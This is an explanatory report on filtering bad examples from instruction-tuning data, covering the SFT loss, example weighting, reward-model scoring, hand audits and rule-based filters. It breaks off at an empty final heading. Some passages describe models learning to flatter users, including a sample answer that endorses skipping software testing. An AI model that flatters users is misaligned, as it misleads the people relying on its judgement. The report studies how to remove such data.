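# Handling low-quality examples in instruction-tuning data for language models

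## How a fine-tuning example changes a chat model, and what makes one bad

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue the pattern by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. After further training on instructions paired with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

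This further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many authors call instruction tuning. The model trains on a pool of examples, each pairing an instruction, or a conversation so far, with the answer it should learn to give. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe preceded ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, uses about a million, most of them written by other language models. No team reads every answer in a pool that large, and some of the answers are poor. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing work suggests the quality of the pool matters more than its size. Lambert also puts quality first, but adds that later training stages can recover from some noise in the SFT data. A developer who stops after SFT doesn't have those stages to rely on.

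### From an example to a change in the model

Before training, software wraps each example in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's message and the model's answer begin and end. It also masks the instruction, so the model receives the instruction as context but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. In a conversation with several turns, some developers train only on the last answer and others train on every answer. Training on every answer makes any poor early reply a training target, when it would otherwise serve only as context.

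The loss measures how improbable the model finds the given answer. For an instruction x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T, a model with parameters θ has the loss

ℓ(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The model computes each token's probability from the example's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Suppose it gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, so the answer's loss is 5.40 as a sum, or 1.80 as an average per token, and most of it comes from the last token.

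Training then adjusts θ in small steps that lower the loss. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit as p − 1, where p is that token's current probability. A training step moves against the gradient, so it pulls this logit up with strength 1 − p, while the logits of all competing tokens go down. In the example above, the three upward pulls are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, with the strongest on the token that the model found least likely.

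This formula doesn't account for whether a token is true or useful. If the third token begins the wrong surname, the model learns the error as strongly as it would have learned the fact. Li and colleagues describe this as both the strength and the weakness of SFT, because an improbable token may be valuable new information or noise, and the loss treats both the same way.

Training on an example also changes the probability of answers that the example does not contain. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and, for 500 of them, tracked the probabilities of fourteen types of answer. The log-probability of the trained answer rose throughout. Rephrasings of it rose at first, because they resemble the trained answer, and fell later. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the trained answer's probability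 pushes the others down, and this effect outweighs the similarity once the model has nearly learned the trained answer. Ungrammatical strings only became less likely. However, the probability of answering question A with the training answer to question B kept rising. Ren hypothesizes that this is one way SFT makes models fabricate. If this holds for larger models too, a bad answer can also worsen responses to other instructions.

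### Weights

Training on a whole pool combines the losses of its examples. With a weight wᵢ for the i-th example, the objective is

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Ordinary SFT sets every wᵢ to 1. Offline filtering fixes each weight at 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) before training. The keep fraction, k, is the share of the pool that is kept. Online weighting computes the weights during training from the current model's behaviour, so the same example may have full weight early in training and almost none by the end.

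*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple online scheme for weighting reasoning problems whose final answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem twice, and the example's weight is one minus the share of correct attempts, so it is 1, 0.5 or 0. The scheme beat ordinary SFT on most of the paper's benchmarks with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The weight measures how much the model has left to learn, not whether the example is sound. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly both times is marked wrong, and the faulty example gets full weight. Loss truncation, by contrast, gives zero weight to the examples on which the current model's loss is highest.

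Weights can also apply to single tokens within an answer. *PriFT* (2026) lists several recent methods that derive these weights from the model being trained. Weights of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the pull towards the given answer, but they cannot reverse it. Li and colleagues state this limit for tokens, and it also applies to whole examples. Skipping a flattering answer keeps the model from learning flattery from that example, but does not train it to stop flattering.

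The way ℓᵢ is computed also weights examples, though less visibly than wᵢ. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), defines the SFT loss as a plain sum over all answer tokens of all examples. A 400-token answer then contributes a hundred times as many terms as a 4-token answer, even though both have wᵢ = 1. Dividing each example's loss by its answer length removes this difference. Two teams that both report "unweighted" training may therefore have given a long, rambling answer quite different influence.

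### Reward models

Offline filtering needs a score for every example before training starts. A reward model can provide this score. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. They train it on pairs of answers to the same instruction, with a label showing which answer a human or AI judge preferred.

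The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the labels. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to instruction x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a judge would choose the first answer. Equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. For this pair, the loss is 0.20 if the judge chose the first answer and 1.70 if the judge chose the second.

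The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82 per cent. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the loss determines which of two answers to the same prompt should score higher, but not whether either answer is good in absolute terms. A filter that sorts a whole pool by score also compares answers to different instructions, which the loss does not do.

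### Four kinds of bad example

Researchers define "quality" in SFT data differently. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, call the term underspecified and define it by results: a measurable property indicates quality if examples with more of it produce a better model for the same number of training tokens. Across 48 fine-tuning runs, the most reliable of their four candidates was the ratio of answer length to instruction length. Models trained on examples with different ratios differed clearly in how well they predicted unseen answers, but much less clearly in the grades a language model gave their own answers. Qin and colleagues instead define quality by content, requiring a clear instruction and a correct, coherent and relevant answer. A one-word answer to a multiple-choice question can meet that definition and still teach the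 model very little.

The content definition is the better guide to what can go wrong in a single example. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) inspected three instruction-tuning datasets and sorted the errors into six categories, including incorrect outputs, factual and arithmetic mistakes, noise and corrupted formatting. They left out toxicity and safety, which they thought needed separate treatment. This report uses four broader categories, chosen because different methods catch them.

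The crudest kind of bad example is broken text, where the answer is truncated, garbled or in the wrong language. For example, an answer about how to descale a kettle might end mid-sentence: "Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts of water and vinegar, bring it to the boil, and then". Real cases in *DONKII* include empty answers and sentences whose words have run together.

Other answers are fluent but unhelpful. For example, a user provides the timetables for two trains and asks which one reaches Leeds before nine, and the answer is "There are many things to consider when choosing a train, and it is always wise to plan ahead." Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the instruction asks for the average of some numbers and the answer is code that could calculate it. Whether such an answer counts as an error is partly a matter of judgement. Their three expert annotators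 sometimes missed crucial details and revised their verdicts in discussion.

Factual errors are harder to notice in a fluent answer because it looks like a good one. "Charlotte Brontë published *Middlemarch* in 1871" is brief and direct, but the novelist is wrong. In Alpaca, a widely used dataset written by a language model, one answer correctly sums five numbers to get 34, then divides by five and gives 6.4 instead of 6.8. Such errors may not be rare. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that 11 of 40 answers randomly sampled from its own training set contained at least one clearly false or fabricated claim. The true rate could be far from 27.5 per cent, because the sample was small and the answers were judged by a single language model without human validation.

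The fourth kind is an answer that shows an unwanted habit, such as flattery. A user writes, "I told my team to skip testing this release, since I wrote the code myself. Sensible?" The answer is, "Absolutely. With your skill, testing would only slow everyone down." Many flattering answers are milder and would seem friendly on their own, but when they recur in the training data, the model learns to agree with whoever is asking.

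Researchers have usually blamed this habit on the later stage of training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that explanation on three open model families with three benchmarks of flattery and undue agreement. By the end of SFT, the models' scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. SFT is not the only source, because the pretrained models already had substantial scores. SFT raised the score in six of the nine comparisons and lowered it in three. The rises were largest on the benchmark of social flattery, where one model went from 41 to 77 per cent. The datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal direction for flattery were all SFT datasets, which the team treats as suggestive evidence, not proof of cause.

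### Hard examples

A hard example is a correct, useful example to which the model assigns low probability. It belongs to none of the four kinds. Qin and colleagues place difficulty under a separate heading, "importance", because it depends on the model as well as on the example. A question about an uncommon disease may be hard for a small model and easy for a large one, whereas the *Middlemarch* error is an error regardless of the model.

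Hard examples and bad examples are easy to confuse because both can have a high loss. Suppose an instruction asks for the number 2026 in base 7. A small model that cannot do the conversion will assign similarly low probabilities to the correct answer, 5623, and to a wrong one such as 5263. Training on either answer would therefore change the model a lot, but only the correct one is useful to train on. Bad examples can also have a low loss. A model that already flatters will easily predict flattery, and a model that often met a popular misconception in pretraining will easily predict that too.

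### An illustrative pool

We can compare methods by applying each one to the same invented pool of 100,000 examples. The numbers are chosen for arithmetic and are not estimates of any real dataset. The pool has 10,000 bad examples and 90,000 good ones, and 9,000 of the good ones are hard.

| Kind of example | Number | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|
| Good, not hard | 81,000 | 81% |
| Good, hard | 9,000 | 9% |
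| Bad: broken text | 3,000 | 3% |
| Bad: fluent but unhelpful | 3,000 | 3% |
| Bad: factually wrong | 3,000 | 3% |
| Bad: flattering | 1,000 | 1% |

If every example has a weight of 1 and its loss is divided by the length of its answer, the bad examples supply a tenth of the terms in the objective. If the loss is summed over tokens instead, and bad answers are on average half as long as good ones, that share drops to about 5 per cent. Keeping a random half of the pool leaves 45,000 good examples and 5,000 bad ones, so a tenth of the examples are still bad.

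We can judge a filter by how many bad examples it leaves in and how many good ones it throws out. Suppose a filter with k = 0.9 removes 10,000 of 100,000 examples, and 6,000 of those removed are bad. The remaining 90,000 then include 4,000 bad examples, or 4.4 per cent, and the filter has discarded 4,000 good ones. How much that loss matters depends on which good examples they were. If all 4,000 came from the 9,000 hard examples, the model has lost 44 per cent of the examples it could have learned most from.

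## Measuring how bad the data is and removing obvious faults

Before cleaning a pool, a developer needs to know roughly how many examples are bad and what is wrong with them. Reading a random sample shows both. Pools usually combine several sources, such as conversations written by paid annotators, posts from public forums and answers generated by other models. The faults differ between sources, so the developer samples each one separately.

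### Auditing a sample by hand

A labeller reads each sampled example in full and marks it as good, broken, unhelpful, factually wrong or flattering. Hard examples count as good. The labeller also has to look up factual claims.

If a share p of n labelled examples is bad, the 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 40 bad examples among 400, p is 10 per cent and the margin is about 3 points, so the true share probably lies between 7 and 13 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* reported 11 false answers in 40, and the same formula gives that share a margin of 14 points.

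To estimate the share of bad examples in the whole pool, the developer weights each source's result by the source's size. Suppose source A supplies 80 per cent of the pool and is 2 per cent bad, while source B supplies 20 per cent and is 42 per cent bad. The pool is then 10 per cent bad, but B holds 84 per cent of the bad examples. Repairing or replacing B would probably help more than filtering the whole pool.

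A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how common a rare fault is. If 1 per cent of examples flatter the user, a sample of 400 will include about four of them, and a count of four is compatible with a true share between 0.3 and 2.5 per cent. Finding none suggests only that the share is below 0.75 per cent, so a pool of 100,000 could still contain up to 750 such examples.

Labellers also disagree, so at least two people should label some of the same examples independently. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.86 for three experts who sorted answers into correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect. A much lower kappa usually means the label definitions need rewriting before anyone labels more.

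### Judging a filter with the same labels

The labelled sample is worth keeping, because it can show how well later filters work. Two measures matter:

precision = bad examples removed ÷ all examples removed

recall = bad examples removed ÷ all bad examples in the pool

The filter described earlier for the invented pool removed 10,000 examples, including 6,000 of the 10,000 bad ones, so its precision and recall are both 60 per cent. A more cautious filter might remove 1,000 examples, 950 of them bad. Its precision would be 95 per cent, but its recall would be only 9.5 per cent.

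If the developer runs the first filter on the 400 labelled examples, it will remove about 40, of which about 24 are bad. That gives a precision of 60 per cent with a margin of 15 points. Labelling 400 of the removed examples narrows the margin to 5 points. Recall takes more labelling to estimate, because the bad examples the filter missed make up only 4.4 per cent of what remains, and a labeller must read many good examples to find them. Recall should also be calculated for each kind of fault, since a filter may catch all the broken text and none of the false claims. If the developer uses the labels to choose the filter's threshold, they should measure the result on a separate labelled set. Even a filter with high precision and recall may not improve the trained model, and the only way to find out is to train models with and without the filter and compare them.

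### How much harm bad examples do

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests how bad examples affect a model by deliberately corrupting 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training examples. The models were GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion), and the tasks were judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French. In one condition, the corrupted examples had wrong answers: the opposite verdict, an answer to another question or an unrelated French sentence. The other two conditions kept the answers correct but added either typing errors to about 10 per cent of the input words or grammatical errors to about 15 per cent.

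| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

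Each task has its own measure, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all nine pairs of model and task, wrong answers at a rate of 20 per cent lowered scores by an average of about 7 per cent relative to the clean score, and a rate of 40 per cent lowered them by 21 per cent. Typing and grammatical errors never lowered scores by more than 6 per cent, and scores often rose slightly.

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Three runs of Llama-2 on reviews with 40 per cent wrong answers, differing only in random seed, had accuracies of 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 per cent. Accuracy also depended on which examples were corrupted. GPT-2 fell from 91.3 to 75.5 per cent on reviews when the corrupted examples were those estimated to have the most influence on the model, but only to 82.3 per cent when they were chosen at random. Errors scattered at random through a real pool may therefore reduce accuracy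 by less than the headline figures.

### Faults in the instruction and faults in the answer

These results suggest that a fault in the answer does more harm than one in the instruction. That fits how SFT works, because the model is trained to reproduce the answer, errors included, while a misspelled instruction only makes the task less clear. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the corrupted answers were entirely wrong and the corrupted inputs kept most of their words.

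In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged instructions more severely. They combined 122,806 examples from three datasets and damaged the instructions in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of them. Each damaged instruction either lost its common function words or had about a quarter of its words shuffled, deleted, replaced, misspelled or padded with extra ones. They left the answers and any accompanying text intact. They then trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

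On undamaged test questions, most scores changed by less than a point. When every training instruction was damaged, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 78.1 to 78.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 80.6 to 80.0 per cent on grade-school mathematics. Some gains were larger when the test questions were damaged too. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks with every question damaged, the same Qwen model scored 54.9 per cent before any fine-tuning, 50.6 per cent after training on clean instructions and 54.8 per cent after training with half the instructions damaged. Damaging the instructions therefore only prevented the loss caused by fine-tuning on clean ones.

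In the harshest test, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words of every instruction in one dataset. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this data scored 62.3 per cent on the reasoning tasks and 58.0 per cent in mathematics, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 per cent with intact instructions. The standard deviations were one to two points. This answers the objection that the corruption was too mild, but these benchmarks may be poor at detecting harm because fine-tuning may barely affect their scores, whether the data is good or bad. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 per cent on MMLU both before and after fine-tuning on clean instructions.

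The distinction holds only if the answer still fits the instruction. If "translate into French" becomes "translate into German" and the answer stays in French, the fault began in the instruction, but the model now trains on a wrong answer.

Wrong answers do more harm in some cases than in others. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, learned grade-school mathematics from worked solutions. Its mean accuracy was 42.0 per cent when all the solutions were correct and 29.2 per cent when half were wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7 per cent on mathematics before training, 66.3 after training on 4,618 long, correct solutions, and 63.1 after training on the same number of solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. Training on the correct solutions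 with their steps in random order left it at 56.1. The larger model probably knew most of the mathematics already and was learning how to organise a long solution, including how to check its work and backtrack. A wrong final answer barely interferes with that. Errors seem to do the most harm when they affect what the example is supposed to teach.

None of this gives a reliable estimate of how much harm a pool that is 10 per cent bad does to a model. Ouyang and colleagues did test that rate, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time in coding, finance, health and law. They write in their abstract that 10 to 25 per cent of incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but in their results section they call the effect insignificant. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data. It is safer to conclude that checking answers should come first,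 and that a misspelled instruction with a good answer is worth keeping, since real users misspell things too.

### Rules that need no learned score

Short programs can find many of the cruder faults. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a current pipeline that the company StepFun used for a model with 196 billion parameters. Rules first remove endlessly repeating text, harmful content and personal information. Specialised models then remove answers that mix languages unnaturally, and a last step removes examples that overlap with benchmarks. The final dataset has 871,000 examples and 7.23 billion tokens. StepFun doesn't report how many examples each step removed or how the model would have performed without this filtering, so we can't tell how well the pipeline works.

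The dataset's mix of sources is another reason an audit should cover each one. General instructions make up 36 per cent of the examples but only 11 per cent of the tokens, whereas recorded sessions of coding agents make up 4 per cent of the examples and 12 per cent of the tokens. A single random sample of 400 examples would include only about 17 of those long sessions.

**Repetition.** Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage. A program can detect this by counting how many runs of, say, eight consecutive tokens have already occurred in the same answer. A 400-token answer has 393 overlapping runs of eight. If a 40-token paragraph appears twice, 33 of them are repeats, or 8.4 per cent. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which sorts a model's own answers for further training, sets thresholds of 3 per cent or less for clean answers and 10 per cent or more for bad ones, so this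 answer would belong to neither group. *JT-DA* (2025) instead drops reasoning in which passages of a fixed length recur more than 20 times. Song lyrics, tables and computer code legitimately contain repetition, so a developer should check the rule's precision on them separately.

**Truncation.** An answer that stops exactly at the generator's length limit is probably incomplete. Other signs are an unclosed code block or a last sentence with no closing punctuation, as in the kettle example. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removing examples if the answer is empty or if it begins with a marked stretch of reasoning that has no closing marker. Each phase of Olmo 3's filtering removed at most 1 per cent of most datasets, so such rules may remove little from data that earlier developers have already cleaned.

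**Language mismatch.** A language identifier, a small program that guesses what language a text is in, can check whether the answer matches the instruction. Translation requests need an exemption, and very short answers contain too little text for a reliable guess. The script matters too. When Meta built Llama 3 in 2024, it checked that Hindi questions typed in Latin letters did not get answers in Devanagari script.

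**Overused phrases.** Meta's early data for Llama 3 also contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. The team wrote rules to remove or edit such examples. Because "I'm sorry" is sometimes the right thing to say, they limited the share of examples containing it instead of banning it. They left finer judgements of quality to later steps such as scoring with a reward model. Such rules usually start from an audit. While inspecting generated data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's staff noticed that some answers took the side of a particular country or party, so they removed every example that matched patterns such as "our party" or "our values". The pattern "our values" would also match a harmless draft of a company's mission statement.

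**Exact duplicates.** An example that appears five times has the same effect on the objective as one with a weight of 5. To find duplicates, a program can convert each example to lower case, remove extra spaces and compute a short fingerprint of the instruction and answer. Examples with the same fingerprint are almost certainly the same, so the program keeps only one. The fingerprint should include the answer because two different answers to one instruction may both be useful.

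**Benchmark leakage.** A training example that contains a test question may be good in itself, but it makes the test useless as a measure of what the model has learned. StepFun looks for shared runs of words and for exact matches after masking the digits, so that a copied arithmetic problem still matches if someone has changed its numbers. Rewording defeats both checks, so *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and can be close for two texts with few words in common. If the similarity in meaning is at least 0.75, or the training text contains at least half of the test question's word runs, an LLM judge reads the pair and decides whether the leak is real. The judge improves the precision of these two measures, which are chosen for recall.

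*Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows why the precision of benchmark decontamination needs checking. Matching examples against benchmarks removed 0 to 1.4 per cent of most SFT sources, but 17.4 per cent (60,367 examples) of one multilingual source. The developers attribute most of these removals to false positives, which means the check's precision on that source was below one half. Labelling a few dozen of the removed examples would reveal such a problem.

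Even precise rules leave most of the bad examples in place. Suppose the rules remove 3,000 examples from the invented pool of 100,000, and 2,700 of these are broken text. Their precision is 90 per cent, and their recall is 90 per cent for broken text but only 27 per cent for all bad examples. The remaining 97,000 examples still include 7,300 bad ones, or 7.5 per cent. Of these bad examples, 300 are broken text and 7,000 are fluent answers that are unhelpful, false or flattering.

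## Scoring examples with a reward model and keeping the top fraction

Most of the bad examples that survive simple rules are fluent, so finding them means judging what each answer is worth. A reward model gives a rough judgement of every example in a large pool. The developer

1. chooses a reward model;
2. runs it on every example to get a score r(x, y) for answer y to instruction x;
3. sorts the examples by score;
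4. keeps the top fraction k and drops the rest;
5. reads examples from both sides of the cut before training on what is left.

Suppose a developer applies this filter to the invented pool of 100,000 examples with k = 80 per cent, and assume it removes 90 per cent of the broken answers, 80 per cent of the unhelpful ones, 30 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the flattering ones. The assumed rates are low for false and flattering answers because a reward model cannot look up facts, and because the human and model preferences it was trained on often favour flattery.

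| Kind of example | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: broken text | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Bad: fluent but unhelpful | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Bad: factually wrong | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Bad: flattering | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Good | 90,000 | 13,900 | 76,100 |
| All | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

The filter removes 6,100 bad examples and 13,900 good ones, so its recall is 61 per cent but its precision is only 30.5 per cent. Of the 80,000 examples left, 4.9 per cent are bad, compared with 10 per cent in a random sample of the same size. About three quarters of the remaining bad examples are false or flattering.

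### Choosing the reward model

Developers usually start choosing a reward model by looking at public benchmarks. Size alone is a poor guide to how well a model scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports average scores on seven benchmarks for a family of open reward models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9, close to the 71.2 of an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion. Two new models with 8 billion parameters average 79.3 and 85.8, depending on which language model Skywork built them from.

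Common benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers to the same instruction, but a filter has to compare answers to different instructions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this second kind of comparison on 378 instructions from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four answers to each instruction for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranked all 1,512 answers, and the researchers kept the top 30 per cent of each ranking. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and a perfect one 3.73. The reward models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, which is 41 to 56 per cent of the possible gain over random selection.

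How a reward model is trained also affects how well it selects examples. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same pairs of answers. A model trained to predict the human ratings selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those chosen by a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Developers should probably prefer a reward model trained to predict ratings. Comparing two or three candidates on the labelled audit sample is safer still, because it shows which one ranks the most bad examples at the bottom.

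### One ranking or several

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same instruction, so it does not determine the overall level of the scores for each instruction. Adding c(x), any number that depends only on the instruction x, to the reward r(x, y) fits the training data exactly as well. Suppose two answers to instruction A score 4 and 2, and two answers to instruction B score 1 and −1. A filter that keeps the top half of these four answers keeps both answers to A. Adding 4 to the scores for B makes them 5 and 3. The predicted preferences stay the same, but the filter now keeps the better answer to each instruction.

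This suggests subtracting each instruction's typical score before ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this by generating twelve reference answers to each instruction and subtracting those answers' average score. The selected answers got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some HelpSteer instructions had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed the part of the raw scores that reflected this difference.

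The raw scores may be less useful on other datasets. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly differ between instructions, yet differences between instructions account for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the six models' scores. In a pool like that, the models score answers to some instructions higher than answers to others for reasons the human raters did not share. It is also unclear how much this affects the trained model. In a preliminary test, the researchers found no difference between models fine-tuned on preference data filtered with and without the subtraction.

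Another reason to rank each topic, language or source separately is to preserve the mix of tasks. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) sampled about 100,000 examples from each of two public pools, the Tülu 3 data and SmolTalk, and kept only those with an excellent instruction and a high reward score, about 80,000 in all. Requests for information made up 25 per cent of the Tülu data and 20 per cent of SmolTalk, but only 12 per cent of the selection. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the selection solved 48.8 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 50.6 and 52.4 per cent after training on the unfiltered samples.

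Djuhera and colleagues then loosened the thresholds for the categories that had shrunk, which brought back 3,000 examples. The coding score rose to 51.2 per cent, and the score on grade-school mathematics rose from 66.6 to 69.5. This is weak evidence, because the coding gain is four problems out of 164. The average over fourteen benchmarks rose only from 48.3 to 48.6, still below the unfiltered SmolTalk sample's 48.9.

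Groups ranked separately can have different values of k. In the earlier pool, source A had 80,000 examples, 2 per cent of them bad, and source B had 20,000, 42 per cent of them bad. With k = 80 per cent for both, even with a perfect ranking, filtering would remove only 4,000 of B's 8,400 bad examples, leaving 4,400. It would also remove 16,000 examples from A, at least 14,400 of them good. Each source's k should be based on the audit of that source.

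### The whole conversation or the last answer

A reward model scores one answer, given everything that came before it. If training uses only the last answer of each conversation, that answer's score is the one to rank by. Meta's SFT examples for Llama 3 had this form, with all earlier turns serving as context.

If training uses every answer in a conversation, each answer needs its own score. Averaging the scores can hide a bad reply. For example, four answers that score 2.0, 1.8, −3.0 and 2.2 average 0.75, which may be well above the cutoff. Ranking conversations by their lowest score avoids this. The developer can also keep the conversation and mask the bad reply from the loss, just as the training software masks instructions.

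Scores for single exchanges and for longer conversations may be on different scales. Djuhera and colleagues started with a tool that scored only the first exchange and adapted it to handle whole conversations. It gave single exchanges a reward that could be any real number and longer conversations a score from 0 to 5, so they had to set a separate threshold for each.

Long examples may be scored on only part of their text, which is easy to overlook. Software that feeds text to a reward model usually cuts off whatever exceeds a length limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut inputs from the end to fit 4,096 tokens, which did little harm with short answers. The StepFun data described in *Step 3.5 Flash* averages about 8,300 tokens per example. With the same limit, the reward model would not receive the end of a typical example, and in a long conversation it might not receive any of the last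 answer.

### A fixed fraction or a fixed threshold

Keeping a fixed fraction determines the size of the final dataset, but at k = 80 per cent it removes a fifth of the pool even if no example is bad. A fixed threshold, such as "keep everything above 0", removes less from a cleaner pool, but a given score does not mean the same thing in every dataset. For five of their six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent of the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent of HelpSteer2.

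Thresholds are more common with LLM judges, language models prompted to grade answers against written criteria. The written scale seems to give each score a fixed meaning. *FineInstructions* (2026), for example, uses a judge with 3.8 billion parameters and keeps the pairs scored 4 or 5 out of 5, where 5 means the answer addresses the question without vague or repetitive content.

Two judges can use the same scale very differently. In *Bagpiper*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) filtered fine-tuning data for a model that understands and generates audio. An LLM judge scored each example from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and they kept the examples averaging above 3. This kept 75 per cent of the pool when the judge was one Qwen model and 100 per cent when it was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

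| Judge | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.38 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.94 | 100% |

The second judge gives nearly every example a score close to the maximum. Raising its threshold from 3 to 4.75 would remove about a quarter of the pool too, but half of its scores lie within a range of 0.19, so small chance differences in scoring could determine which examples are removed. Neither judge was independent of the data, because Tian and colleagues had used both models to write it. Before relying on a threshold, a developer should plot the scores and check what share of each source the threshold would remove.

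### Choosing k

The audit gives a first estimate of k. If 10 per cent of the pool is bad, a perfect scorer would let the developer keep the top k = 90 per cent, but a real scorer has to remove more than 10 per cent to catch most of the bad examples. To find out how much more, the developer scores the 400 labelled examples, sorts them by score and counts the bad ones in each group of 20, starting from the lowest scores.

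In the invented pool, the four lowest-scoring slices of 20 might contain 14, 6, 3 and 1 bad examples, with 16 more among the other 320. The bottom slice is 70 per cent bad and clearly worth dropping. The fourth slice is 5 per cent bad, as are the examples above it, so dropping it does no more good than dropping 20 examples at random. On these counts, k = 85 per cent looks better than 80. Slices of 20 are small, so it is worth labelling another hundred or two examples around the likely cut.

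Developers need trial runs at several values of k to measure how much the model loses when good examples are removed, because an audit can't show this. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), small classifiers gave each answer a total score from 0 to 5, and the researchers trained a model on the top 10 per cent, the top 20 per cent and so on. Performance rose at first, fell as weaker examples were added, then recovered once there was enough data. The selected subsets usually beat random ones. Comparing only two values of k can therefore mislead. If performance falls between 30 and 50 per cent, a developer who tests only those two values may conclude that less data is always better and never try 90 per cent.

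Trial runs take less compute on a sample of the pool, and Djuhera and colleagues used about a tenth of theirs. But the best k for the sample may be wrong for the full pool. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* interprets its curve to mean that quality matters most when data is scarce and that quantity may matter more as the dataset grows. If so, the best k will depend on how many examples remain as well as what share of them is good.

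### Reading both sides of the cut

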